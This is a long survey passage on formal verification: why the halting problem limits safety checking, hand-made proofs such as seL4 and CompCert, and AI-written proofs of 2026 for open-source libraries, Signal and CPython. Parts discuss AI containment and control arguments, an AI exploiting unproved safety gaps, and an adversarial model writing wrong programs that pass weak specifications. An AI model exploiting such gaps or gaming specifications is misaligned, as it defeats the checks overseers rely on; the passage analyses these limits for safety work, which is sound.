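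Most programs are unlike the ones in the impossibility proofs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Watching for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but watching for 64 steps missed only two programs in total, and watching for 128 missed none. The experiment suggests that hard cases are rare unless somebody sets out to write one. However, random strings of instructions are weak evidence about software that people write, and an attacker can delay a violation for as long as they like.

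### Ways out

The simplest way around the halting problem is to reject some safe programs. The Linux kernel does this with eBPF, a system for running small programs that extend the kernel. A verifier admits only the programs it can show to be safe, and programmers have to rewrite any safe program it rejects.

Another way is proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe. Turing's theorem limits what a computer can work out from a program's text alone, but the author usually has some reason to think the program works and can supply the invariants. This shifts the work of finding the proof to whoever knows the program best. It doesn't get around the theorem, since safe programs are still rejected when no proof is available.

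Designers can also restrict the language so that every program finishes, for example by banning loops without a fixed limit. Alternatively, the computer can stop each program after T steps. Whether a program breaks a rule within T steps is decidable, because one can run it in a sandbox for T steps and check.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker cannot, in general, answer that last question faster by reading the code. The proof uses a program much like contrary. This program calls the checker on its own text and does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before step T, the program has time left to make the answer wrong. A checker that is always right therefore has to take roughly T steps on this program, about as many as running it would take. Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the program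 for the full time was right at every limit, and the other seven were wrong at every limit. Faster checkers can still be useful, but they must sometimes abstain or make mistakes.

### Designing programs to be verifiable

In response to objections based on the halting problem, Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research argues that nobody has to verify software in general, because engineers can design their systems so that proofs about them are possible. The physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro propose in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that powerful AI should consist of proof-carrying code, running on hardware that can run nothing else.

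For example, suppose a loop starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps. Nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture, which says that the loop finishes for every starting number, so a program containing this loop has no known proof of termination. Adding a counter that stops the loop after a million rounds and reports failure makes the proof trivial, with the number of rounds left as the termination measure. The new program's guarantee is slightly weaker because it may report failure, but most users would never notice.

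This reply to the halting problem is right. Verified systems such as seL4 exist because people designed them with the proof in mind. But the reply doesn't help verify the enormous amount of software that people have already written without planning for a proof, and it is hard to apply to two kinds of system that matter for AI.

The halting problem limits what engineers can prove about software that runs other programs, such as a web browser, an operating system or an AI agent that writes and executes code. Engineers can't prove what every script on every web page will compute, but they can prove that no script reads the user's files if the browser checks for and blocks every attempt to open one. The proof covers any script, including one written in a Turing-complete language, because it depends only on the browser's check. This method works only for forbidden acts that the computer can recognise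 when they are attempted, such as opening a file. The computer can't recognise harm to a person in the same way.

The other is a trained neural network, whose details come from training rather than an engineer's plan. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this and expect that the deployed proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks. They hope that AI can turn what the networks have learned into ordinary code. The halting theorem doesn't settle whether that is feasible, which is an open engineering question.

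### Finite memory

Strictly speaking, the halting theorem does not apply to real computers, because their memory is limited and a Turing machine's is not. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without outside input, it must be repeating a cycle. Running it for that long would therefore settle whether it ever does the forbidden thing.

State explosion makes this of little help in practice. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) add in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that checking a computer this way takes a much larger computer, which would itself need checking by a still larger one. Pérez-Acle proves a weaker version of this claim, that a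 checker that is always right about programs using m bits of memory must itself use almost m bits or more.

A checker may not always need an astronomical amount of time. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that checking a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and any amount of time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general algorithm, but nobody has proved it. A system with a large number of states can still have a short proof. For example, the invariant of the division routine covers every pair of numbers in a few lines.

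Gumbau Mezquita also argues that the limit applies in principle even to computers with finite memory. The reasoning is that an AI that rewrites itself would need a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might turn into, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide whether a statement is true in all finite structures. But the theorem concerns finite structures with no limit on their size. A computer with fixed memory is a single finite system however often it rewrites its code, because the code is stored in that memory. For an AI that keeps acquiring hardware, the theorem does rule out a general algorithm, but a proof about one design is still possible. The binary search proof in ordinary arithmetic, for instance, covers lists of every length.

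### Does every safe system have a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue hopefully that, because computers have finite memory, any safety property that holds for a computer can be proved. They also warn that if a safety property has no proof, "there must be a way to violate it", and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, in which mathematicians usually state their axioms. By this theorem, if a statement is true in every interpretation of some axioms, those axioms prove it. An interpretation is any collection of objects, finite or infinite, for which the axioms are true. (Logicians call this a "model", but it is different from the model M of a machine.) So if a safety claim has no proof, it is false in at least one interpretation. Tegmark and Omohundro take this interpretation to be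 a way of breaking the real system.

If a computer has finite memory and a complete description of how it works, whether it can violate a safety requirement can in principle be settled by proof, without relying on Gödel's work. A model checker with unlimited time would either find a violation or finish listing every reachable state, and the finished list would prove that no violation can occur.

For a computer with one kilobyte of memory, the list might have up to 2⁸¹⁹² entries, far too many for anyone to store or check. A much shorter proof may exist, but nothing guarantees that. So when people look for a proof and fail, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe with a proof that is too long or too hard to find. In the second case, there is no hole for an AI to exploit, however capable it is.

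A violation can also exist but be practically impossible to find. For example, a lock might open only for a secret 256-bit key. An intruder could guess the key, so "no intruder ever opens the lock" is false and cannot be proved. Yet trying every key at a billion a second would take more than 10⁶⁰ years. A more useful goal is to prove that a break-in is extremely unlikely. Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs about probabilities among the problems they want researchers to solve.

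Without a limit on memory, the argument fails. Consider a program that lists every consequence of ZFC, the standard set-theory axioms for mathematics, one by one and erases the disk if it finds a contradiction. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) discusses a machine of this kind. If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, the program never erases the disk. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the program is safe.

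Because ZFC has no proof that the program is safe, the completeness theorem implies that there is an interpretation of ZFC in which the program erases the disk. In that interpretation, the erasure comes after a "nonstandard" number of steps, which is larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other number reachable by counting. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) describes how a machine can "halt" in this way inside a formal theory. No real computer reaches such a step, so the interpretation does not describe a possible attack.

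On a real computer, a proof about the same program is possible again, because one could trace the program until it runs out of memory or repeats a state. That proof might be as long as the run. Accepting "ZFC is consistent" as an extra axiom allows a proof of a few lines, but the axiom then becomes part of the trusted base.

Tegmark and Omohundro's policy doesn't depend on this argument. They could defend it on the simpler ground that without a proof, nobody knows for certain whether a violation exists.

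### Theorems about AI

Several papers apply the theorems of Turing, Rice and Gödel to AI, and press coverage has presented some of them as showing that safe AI is impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world D as input, acts on the world, and can simulate any Turing machine. To contain it, a control procedure must block R when running it on D would harm humans, and allow it otherwise. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every R and D, whether harm will follow, using the disk-erasing argument with "harm humans" in place of "erase the disk". It concludes that containment is impossible.

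The theorem is correct, but the conclusion depends on a demanding definition of containment. A control procedure that blocks every harmful action and some harmless ones doesn't meet that definition, although most people would be glad to have it. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, people will have to accept a small error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. All of those errors could be harmless machines judged to be harmful.

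CSER objects that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program as part of itself. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and execute code. No algorithm can predict the result of every piece of code such an agent might run, but engineers can still restrict what the code can access. Alfonseca and colleagues also illustrated the practical difficulty with about 40 five-state Turing machines that nobody had been able to prove either halt or run forever. Blanchard and colleagues have since settled the question for all five-state machines.

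Melo and colleagues accept the impossibility result and look for ways to ensure alignment despite it. They assume a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. An AI model is aligned if the judge returns true for its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for all models, so they propose building models that always halt. Alignment is decidable for a network that takes inputs of L bits and performs a fixed amount of computation, because one could test all 2ᴸ inputs, but this is infeasible for realistic values of L. They also suggest a less computationally demanding method, which is to run the judge on each output and substitute a harmless default whenever it returns false.

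The paper's title overstates the result, because halting alone does not make alignment decidable. Consider a program that takes a number n, simulates Q for n steps, and gives a forbidden answer if Q has halted by then. It halts on every input, but it is free of forbidden answers exactly when Q never halts, so the limit on input size is essential. The output filter does work for any model that halts, and it is probably the paper's most useful idea. But its guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main difficulty. They also warn that putting a halting model in a loop, as AI agents do, can produce a system that doesn't halt, unless something like a step counter stops it.

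Gumbau Mezquita makes the strongest claim, that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. The theorem behind this claim assumes a method of self-modification that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A system does not meet that assumption if it replaces itself only with programs whose safety proofs have passed a sound checker. The claim also has trivial counterexamples. For example, a program that prints its version number and stops, and whose updates only raise that number by one, is provably harmless even though it never stops changing what it computes.

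*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, as the paper defines those terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem that a human can provably solve.

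In the simplest version of the proof, the AI system A always finishes, and its task is to say whether programs halt. The test program runs A on the program's own text. If A answers that the program halts, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. If A is safe, it cannot answer "halts", because that would be false. So the program stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A can never give the correct answer. The result also holds under some weaker assumptions. With a time limit of T steps, there is a question that has a short human proof, but a safe system must abstain on it unless it runs for nearly T steps.

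In this theorem, "safe" means truthful, not harmless. The definition of AGI is also very strict, since a system fails it by missing a single puzzle built around that system. People have the same weakness. If someone is asked, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", both "yes" and "no" would be false. If they stay silent, the correct answer is "no", but only other people can truthfully say so. Panigrahy and Sharan note that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. For deciding which programs may run, a checker that never accepts an unsafe program and sometimes answers "don't know" is good enough, as long as the computer treats "don't know" as a refusal.

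## How much software has been verified, and at what cost

A computer that runs only programs with a safety proof is practical only if programmers can produce the proofs with a reasonable amount of work. For decades most could not. By 2025 people had verified a small number of critical programs by hand, the largest taking many person-years. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems wrote proofs about code in 123 existing libraries and about the encryption in the messaging app Signal, and each project took a few weeks. Writing proofs now takes far less work than it did, while the work of deciding what to prove and modelling the machine has fallen by much less.

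### Two proofs made by hand

The seL4 microkernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes it as the first general-purpose kernel with a proof of full functional correctness from its C code to its specification. The theorem is that the C code never does anything the abstract specification doesn't allow:

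Runs(C code) ⊆ Runs(abstract specification)

The specification describes what each request to the kernel should achieve, but not how the kernel stores its data. For instance, it might treat the programs waiting to run as a plain list, where the C code has records connected by memory addresses. The proof therefore starts with a relation that pairs each C state with the abstract state it represents. If C state c represents abstract state a, and the code moves from c to c′, the proof has to show that the specification allows a move from a to some state a′ that c′ represents. If the starting states match and every possible step has this property, the C state and the abstract state stay matched through a run of any length.

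Later proofs extended the result to the compiled binary and to security. One shows that the kernel enforces its access rules, and another shows that information does not flow between programs the kernel is supposed to keep apart.

The original seL4 proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines for each line of C. Published figures for the labour range from 11 to 22 person-years because they count different things. Its developers put the whole proof at about 20 person-years. Roughly nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, which leaves the 11 that *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) reports. The survey's figure of 22 probably also includes the two or so person-years spent designing and writing the kernel. The developers expected a second project of this kind to take eight person-years, about twice the effort of building the same kernel without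 a proof.

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which presents an operating system built on seL4, puts the cost of verifying seL4 at about $350 per line of code, or roughly $3 million in total. At that price, a proof for the Linux kernel, which has around 40 million lines, would cost $14 billion. That is probably too low, because the effort grows faster than the program. The paper cites a finding that verification effort scales with the square of the size of the specification, so doubling the specification's size quadruples the effort.

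This is a good reason to build systems from small parts. Splitting the specification into n equal parts gives a total effort of

n × k(s/n)² = ks²/n

so ten parts would need a tenth of the work. That assumes the split adds nothing to the specification, and that no part can interfere with another. A verified kernel helps with the second assumption because it keeps the parts separate while they run.

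seL4 itself is small partly because a microkernel leaves so much out. The survey points out that complicated jobs such as memory management happen outside the kernel, where the proof doesn't apply.

CompCert's theorem is about a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. It guarantees that the translation preserves meaning:

if CompCert turns program P into Q, then Behaviours(Q) ⊆ Behaviours(P)

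The relation is "⊆" rather than "=" because C sometimes lets the compiler choose, for example, which of two function calls to evaluate first. The theorem applies only to programs whose behaviour the C standard defines. It would also be true of a compiler that rejected every program, so users have to try CompCert to find out that it compiles real code. CompCert's great advantage is that one proof benefits every program compiled with it. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

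People also verified other systems by hand. An early one was Kit, a kernel of about 300 lines of machine language for an imaginary computer. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, describes several verified file systems, including FSCQ, which has a proof about what happens to the data if the computer crashes. All of this is a tiny fraction of the world's software.

### Benchmarks for AI-written proofs

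Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make formal verification mainstream. AI would make proofs cheap enough for people to verify more software, and they would have more reason to, because a proof could replace human review of AI-written code. By November 2026, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, found it hard to argue that this hadn't happened.

Researchers first measured the change on small problems. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. In vericoding, an AI system receives a formal specification and has to write both the program and everything the verifier needs to accept it. The name is a play on "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in ordinary language and accept whatever code the AI produces. A typical vericoding task would be to return the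 largest number in a list. The specification requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every element, and the AI system must supply the loop and its invariant.

Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differ between languages, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. The benchmark also includes 157 problems from Verina in both Dafny and Verus, which allow a better comparison. The best single model solved 76.4% of them in Dafny and 30.7% in Verus.

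Dafny and Verus both send their verification conditions to an SMT solver, so the gap between them more likely comes from Rust, the language Verus programs are written in, than from the solver alone. Rust has strict rules about which part of a program may change a piece of data. Verus also requires a proof that machine integers don't overflow, while Dafny's standard integers have no limit. In Lean, the proof's author often has to write out steps that a solver would find.

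Scores also depend on whether the models' results are pooled. If a problem counts as solved when any of the nine models solves it, the Verina results rise to 87.3% in Dafny and 46.8% in Verus. The benchmark's paper also reports that the best score on DafnyBench, where the program already exists and the AI system only has to add the missing hints, rose from 68% to about 96% in roughly a year. But the 68% came from one model, and the 96% counts every problem solved by any model. The best single model reached 89.2%, still a large improvement.

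Adding a description in ordinary language didn't help. In Verus, the combined score on the Verina problems fell from 46.8% to 37.8%. This suggests the models had trouble with the proof rather than with understanding the task.

These results are more than a year old, and all the tasks are short and self-contained. Newer tests are closer to real work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark to cover a wide range of tasks and adds Dalek Bench, in which an AI system completes or repairs Lean proofs inside an existing code base. But the strongest evidence about current systems comes from projects on software that people already use.

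### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented the largest such project, a collaboration with the start-up Theorem. Claude proved that programs built from 123 open-source libraries do not crash. Nobody had designed these libraries to be verified, so the project is evidence against the view that verification works only for software designed for it.

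The researchers needed a specification for each library and found one in its fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and reports any crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source software. For each test, a developer has written a short entry point that takes a block of bytes and hands it to the library:

```
entry_point(data, size):
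    parse(data, size)
    return
```

The developer who writes this expects it to work for all data, although the fuzzer can try only some. The researchers turned the expectation into a formal statement about the compiled program. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports it, the statement is roughly:

for every input shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion

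An assertion is a check that programmers write into their code, such as "this length is never negative". Claude proved statements of this form for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The number of possible inputs below the size limit has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could come close to trying them all.

In the notation "P satisfies S in M", P is a compiled program for RISC-V, a family of processors with an openly published instruction set. The model M includes the RISC-V instructions, the relevant behaviour of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. M covers only programs that are single-threaded (they do one thing at a time) and static (they contain all the library code they need).

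Verifying compiled code means the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. It also avoids some problems with C, which leaves the result of an overflowing signed sum undefined, while a processor's add instruction always has a definite result. But the theorem covers only that binary. Compiling the same library for a phone or a laptop produces different instructions, which the RISC-V proof doesn't cover.

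OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from a Russian technology news site, gives a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq for the proofs, and about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. Keles writes of "a billion lines of Rocq" for the project. The lower total is a better measure of the library proofs. Multiplying 239 entry points by 600,000 lines gives 143 million, fairly close to 180 million, while a billion would mean more than four million lines for each entry point. The billion may include other work from the project or attempts that didn't make it into the final proofs.

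The typical proof has 600,000 lines for 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, while seL4's has 23 lines per line of C. The difference per line of source code is larger, because one line of C can become many instructions. The proof also has to cover the library routines in a static binary, such as those that allocate memory. An AI system also has less reason than a person to look for a short proof, because nobody has to type it.

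While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, a buffer overflow in the widely used XML-parsing library libexpat, now has an official vulnerability number, CVE-2026-56132. Fuzzing finds such a bug only if it happens to try an input that triggers it. A proof has to account for every path through the program, so it can't be completed if any path writes outside its allocated memory, however rarely an input takes that path.

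The theorem covers only crashes, so a library could return the wrong answer every time and still satisfy it, unless an assertion in the test caught the error. A library could also crash in functions that the tests never call. Where Claude fixed a bug first, the theorem applies to the repaired program and gives no guarantee for the old version. Claude could not prove some targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, along with the proofs for targets that needed no changes. OpenNET adds that the model omits multiple threads, libraries that a program loads while running, and faulty hardware.

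Two other results from the project concern correct behavior, not only crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the document that defines the zlib format. The kernel code already runs on a vast number of machines, whereas a program has to switch to lean-zip, the AI-written version in Lean, to benefit from its proof. Claude also wrote in Rust an interpreter for part of Python, with a Verus proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves.

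### AlphaProof Code and Signal

A proof that a messaging program doesn't crash is of limited use to someone who wants privacy, because the program could still send every message unencrypted. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof about secrecy, written by agents in a system called AlphaProof Code. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, describe the proof as covering Signal's core cryptographic protections "down to machine instructions".

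The project took four weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the researchers verified a small command-line program they had built, not the Signal app itself. The program uses libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption, and they compiled it for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture used in most phones. It sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages, but leaves out group chats. The proof also excludes key generation, which is a significant omission because an attacker who can guess a key doesn't need to break the encryption.

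Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, explains that AI models first translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications and human experts reviewed every one. Other agents then wrote the proofs. The specifications cover four main properties:

- Confidentiality means that an attacker cannot read the messages.
- Authenticity means that an attacker cannot forge a message from one of the two people.
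- Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes private again some time after a theft, because the two phones keep replacing their keys.

No proof can establish these properties absolutely, because nobody has proved that the underlying encryption is unbreakable. Cryptographers deal with this in two ways, and the project used both.

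A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect. The attacker may intercept, copy, delay or replace encrypted messages, but can never decrypt one without the right key. Such a proof can rule out every attack that exploits the order or content of the messages, but not a mathematical attack on the encryption itself. DeepMind's symbolic proof shows that the handshake, the exchange that sets up a session, stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer.

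A computational proof is closer to reality because the attacker can be any program that runs for a feasible time. The theorem limits the attacker's chance of success. It is proved by reduction, which means showing that any program with a good chance of breaking the protocol could be converted into one that breaks a basic operation, such as the key exchange. The protocol is therefore secure if those operations are. The project's computational proofs cover all four properties, but only for attackers without a quantum computer.

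Therefore, unless the proofs from these two methods assume perfect encryption, they don't show that the contents of a whole conversation would stay secret from a quantum attacker.

To test whether their specifications were strong enough to detect real mistakes, the researchers restored two historical bugs in test versions of Signal. The agents proved that each bug violated one of the symbolic theorems. This is better evidence than a failed proof, since a verifier can also fail on correct programs. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

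The published line counts for this project also differ. Kohli and Chaudhuri's summary reports more than three million lines of Lean for the proof of the core protections. EconoTimes, citing the research paper, reports about 6.5 million lines for all the proof code the agents generated, and Ganglani gives a similar figure of over six million. The smaller and larger counts are consistent if the smaller one covers only part of the agents' output.

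The proof relies on about 26,000 lines of security specifications and definitions of what AArch64 instructions do, about three times the length of seL4's C code. This figure matters more than the previous two for deciding whether to believe the result. Lean's kernel checks the millions of lines of proof, so nobody has to read them, but no program can confirm that the 26,000 lines mean what they should. A careful reader covering 200 lines an hour would need more than three working weeks to read them. The agents reduced another part of the human work by flagging only about 1% of the code base for closer review.

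Ganglani objects to headlines that present the result as proof that Signal has no bugs, and notes that the project didn't check for crashes or memory leaks. In the two large projects of 2026, Anthropic's proofs show that the libraries don't crash, but mostly don't establish what they compute. DeepMind's proofs show what an attacker can learn, but not that the program keeps running.

### Python without a definition

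Anthropic got ready-made specifications from fuzz tests, and DeepMind could use definitions of secrecy that cryptographers had developed over decades. Most software has neither advantage. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) deals with an extreme example of software that lacks a specification. CPython runs almost all Python code, but Python has no precise written definition. It has a manual, but in unusual cases the correct behavior is whatever CPython does.

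Andrews and Zhang set Claude Opus 5.5 to copying CPython's C functions into Lean, line by line. One of these functions counts the numbers in a range. For a range that goes up from lo towards hi in steps of a given size, the formula is

1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step

where the division rounds down. From 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3, this gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The C code does this arithmetic with 64-bit numbers that wrap round, so the Lean copy has to wrap round as well. Otherwise the theorem would have the same fault as the textbook proof of binary search and describe a program that doesn't exist.

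The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. An agent that had not written the copy then decided whether to accept it. By November the agents had produced 613,318 lines of Lean with 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and 4,071 functions had passed review. That is 16% of CPython, not counting code such as memory bookkeeping. Coverage is 35% for the built-in types but only 10% for the interpreter's core.

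The Lean theorems are about the copies. Tests connect each copy to the real C code, so a difference that appears on only one input in a billion could go unnoticed. Anthropic's Python interpreter has a similar weakness. The researchers compared it with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The other roughly 850 programs involved known edge cases. Verifying the binary directly avoids this problem but requires a model of the processor and much longer proofs.

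The unfinished CPython project has already led to 418 bug reports, about one for every ten accepted functions. Andrews and Zhang estimate that about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt memory from ordinary Python code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a smaller example. Boris Cherny, who leads the development of the programming tool Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise one of Anthropic's own code packages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't show whether the code is correct. An AI system that chooses its own theorems and model of the code may have left out whatever would have exposed the next bug.

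### The projects compared

The table compares the main projects. Its line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, because AI systems often write longer proofs than people do, and a proof about machine instructions is longer than one about source code.

| Program | Size | What the proof establishes | Length of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | The C code does only what the specification allows | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 11 person-years, or 20 with tools |
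| CompCert | A compiler for most of C | Compiled programs behave like their source code | 8 times the length of the compiler | Several person-years |
| 239 entry points in 123 libraries | About 18,000 RISC-V instructions in a typical binary | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | About 180 million lines of Rocq | A few weeks |
| Signal test program | One AArch64 binary using libsignal | Secrecy and authenticity of two-person chats, under assumptions about the encryption | About 6.5 million lines of Lean | Four weeks |
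| CPython, 16% so far | 4,071 functions | Properties of Lean copies of the functions | 613,318 lines of Lean, including the copies | AI agents running Opus 5.5 |

The Signal project took four weeks, so even a team of ten would have spent less than one person-year on it, compared with 11 person-years for seL4. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the two projects proved different things about different programs, and DeepMind could build on years of earlier work, including Lean itself and existing definitions of Signal's security.

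### Which costs have fallen

The clearest measure of how fast proofs can now be written comes from mathematics. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, or more than a million lines a day. At that rate, it would write 200,000 lines, the length of the seL4 proof, in about four hours, although a line of the seL4 proof probably contains more than a line of Claude's.

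The work used about six billion output tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates. At an illustrative price of $25 per million, these would cost $150,000, not counting the text the model read. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after switching to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which others, so that many agents could work on separate parts.

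Computing time costs money too, but it is easier to buy than expert labour. This matters for maintaining proofs as well as writing new ones. Whenever programmers change a verified program, part of its proof stops working. Having to repair proofs by hand discouraged people from verifying programs that changed often, but an AI system can attempt the repair each time.

Checking that a proof establishes the right thing can be much harder for software than it was for Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem fits on one line, and a program confirmed that Claude's version of that line matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library, which settled whether Claude had proved the right theorem. For the Signal program, the equivalent of that line is 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company verifies software, write that as proofs become easier to produce,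 the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

AI has also reduced the work these tasks require. In the Signal project, models drafted the formal specifications, and in the CPython project they wrote the Lean copies. But a proof checker can't reject a bad specification as it would a bad proof, so DeepMind had experts review every specification. Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of this work by reusing fuzz tests. This approach requires developers to have written the tests, and it can prove only what a fuzz test can express, usually that nothing crashes. Someone who wants to prove that accounting software applies the tax rules correctly still has to formalise those rules.

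The work of modelling a program's environment depends on how much of it the program uses. The autumn's three binary-level projects each needed a formal model of a processor, and they chose three different ones: RISC-V, AArch64 and x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof, made with frontier AI models and expert guidance, about an entire 64-bit x86 program running on Linux. Leip notes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Threads are harder still to model because their steps can interleave, and two threads with 20 steps each can run in more than 137 billion orders. Most large programs, including web browsers and the servers that run AI models, use many threads, so the simplified setting of Anthropic's library proofs doesn't fit them.

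Some of this modelling has to be done only once. An accurate model of AArch64 can be reused in every later proof about an AArch64 program, and a model of Linux can be reused in the same way. Specifications are less reusable. A precise statement of what Signal must keep secret may help the next team that verifies a messaging app, but it won't help a team verifying a spreadsheet.

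## How verified software can still fail

A formally verified program can still be wrong, which often surprises non-specialists, as Regehr notes. It can fail if the specification leaves something out, the model differs from the real machine, or the checker has a bug.

### Specifications that leave something out

Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of numbers and writes this specification:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

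If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a verifier will accept a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list counts as ordered because it has no two elements to compare.

The specification needs a second clause that connects the output to the input, and the obvious candidates are too weak. If the output only has to be as long as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If the two lists must also contain the same numbers, a program can still turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 2]. The clause that works is that the output is a permutation of the input, which means that every value occurs equally often in both:

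for every value v, count(v, output) = count(v, input)

Together, the two clauses allow only one output for each input, because all copies of the smallest value must come first, then all copies of the next smallest, and so on. But they don't limit the running time. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the sorted one also meets the specification. For 20 different numbers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years.

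A specification can also fail by assuming something impossible. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI tool that had to translate the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into Lean. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Since any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, the false step became provable. Every program likewise satisfies a specification whose precondition can never be met.

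### Specifications written by AI

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 164 small programming problems. Each model read a description and a working program and wrote a specification in Rocq. To pass, the specification had to accept the correct outputs, about 756 per problem, and reject ten wrong ones produced by versions of the program with small deliberate errors. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the problems, and the worst passed on 1%.

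These scores probably understate the quality of the specifications. To show that a specification accepts a correct output, a language model had to write a Rocq proof, and a failed proof counted against the specification. When the researchers ran the same procedure on specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, the best model completed the proofs for all the correct outputs on only 30% of problems. Many of the failures therefore reflect weak proof-writing in models from 2025.

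*VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured weak specifications more directly by attacking them. One AI model wrote a specification, and a stronger one wrote a program that met the specification but gave wrong answers. For the sorting specification without its second clause, that program could be the one that returns an empty list. Given [3, 1, 2], it returns [], which is wrong but which the weak specification accepts. That input and output become a new test, and any later specification that accepts them fails.

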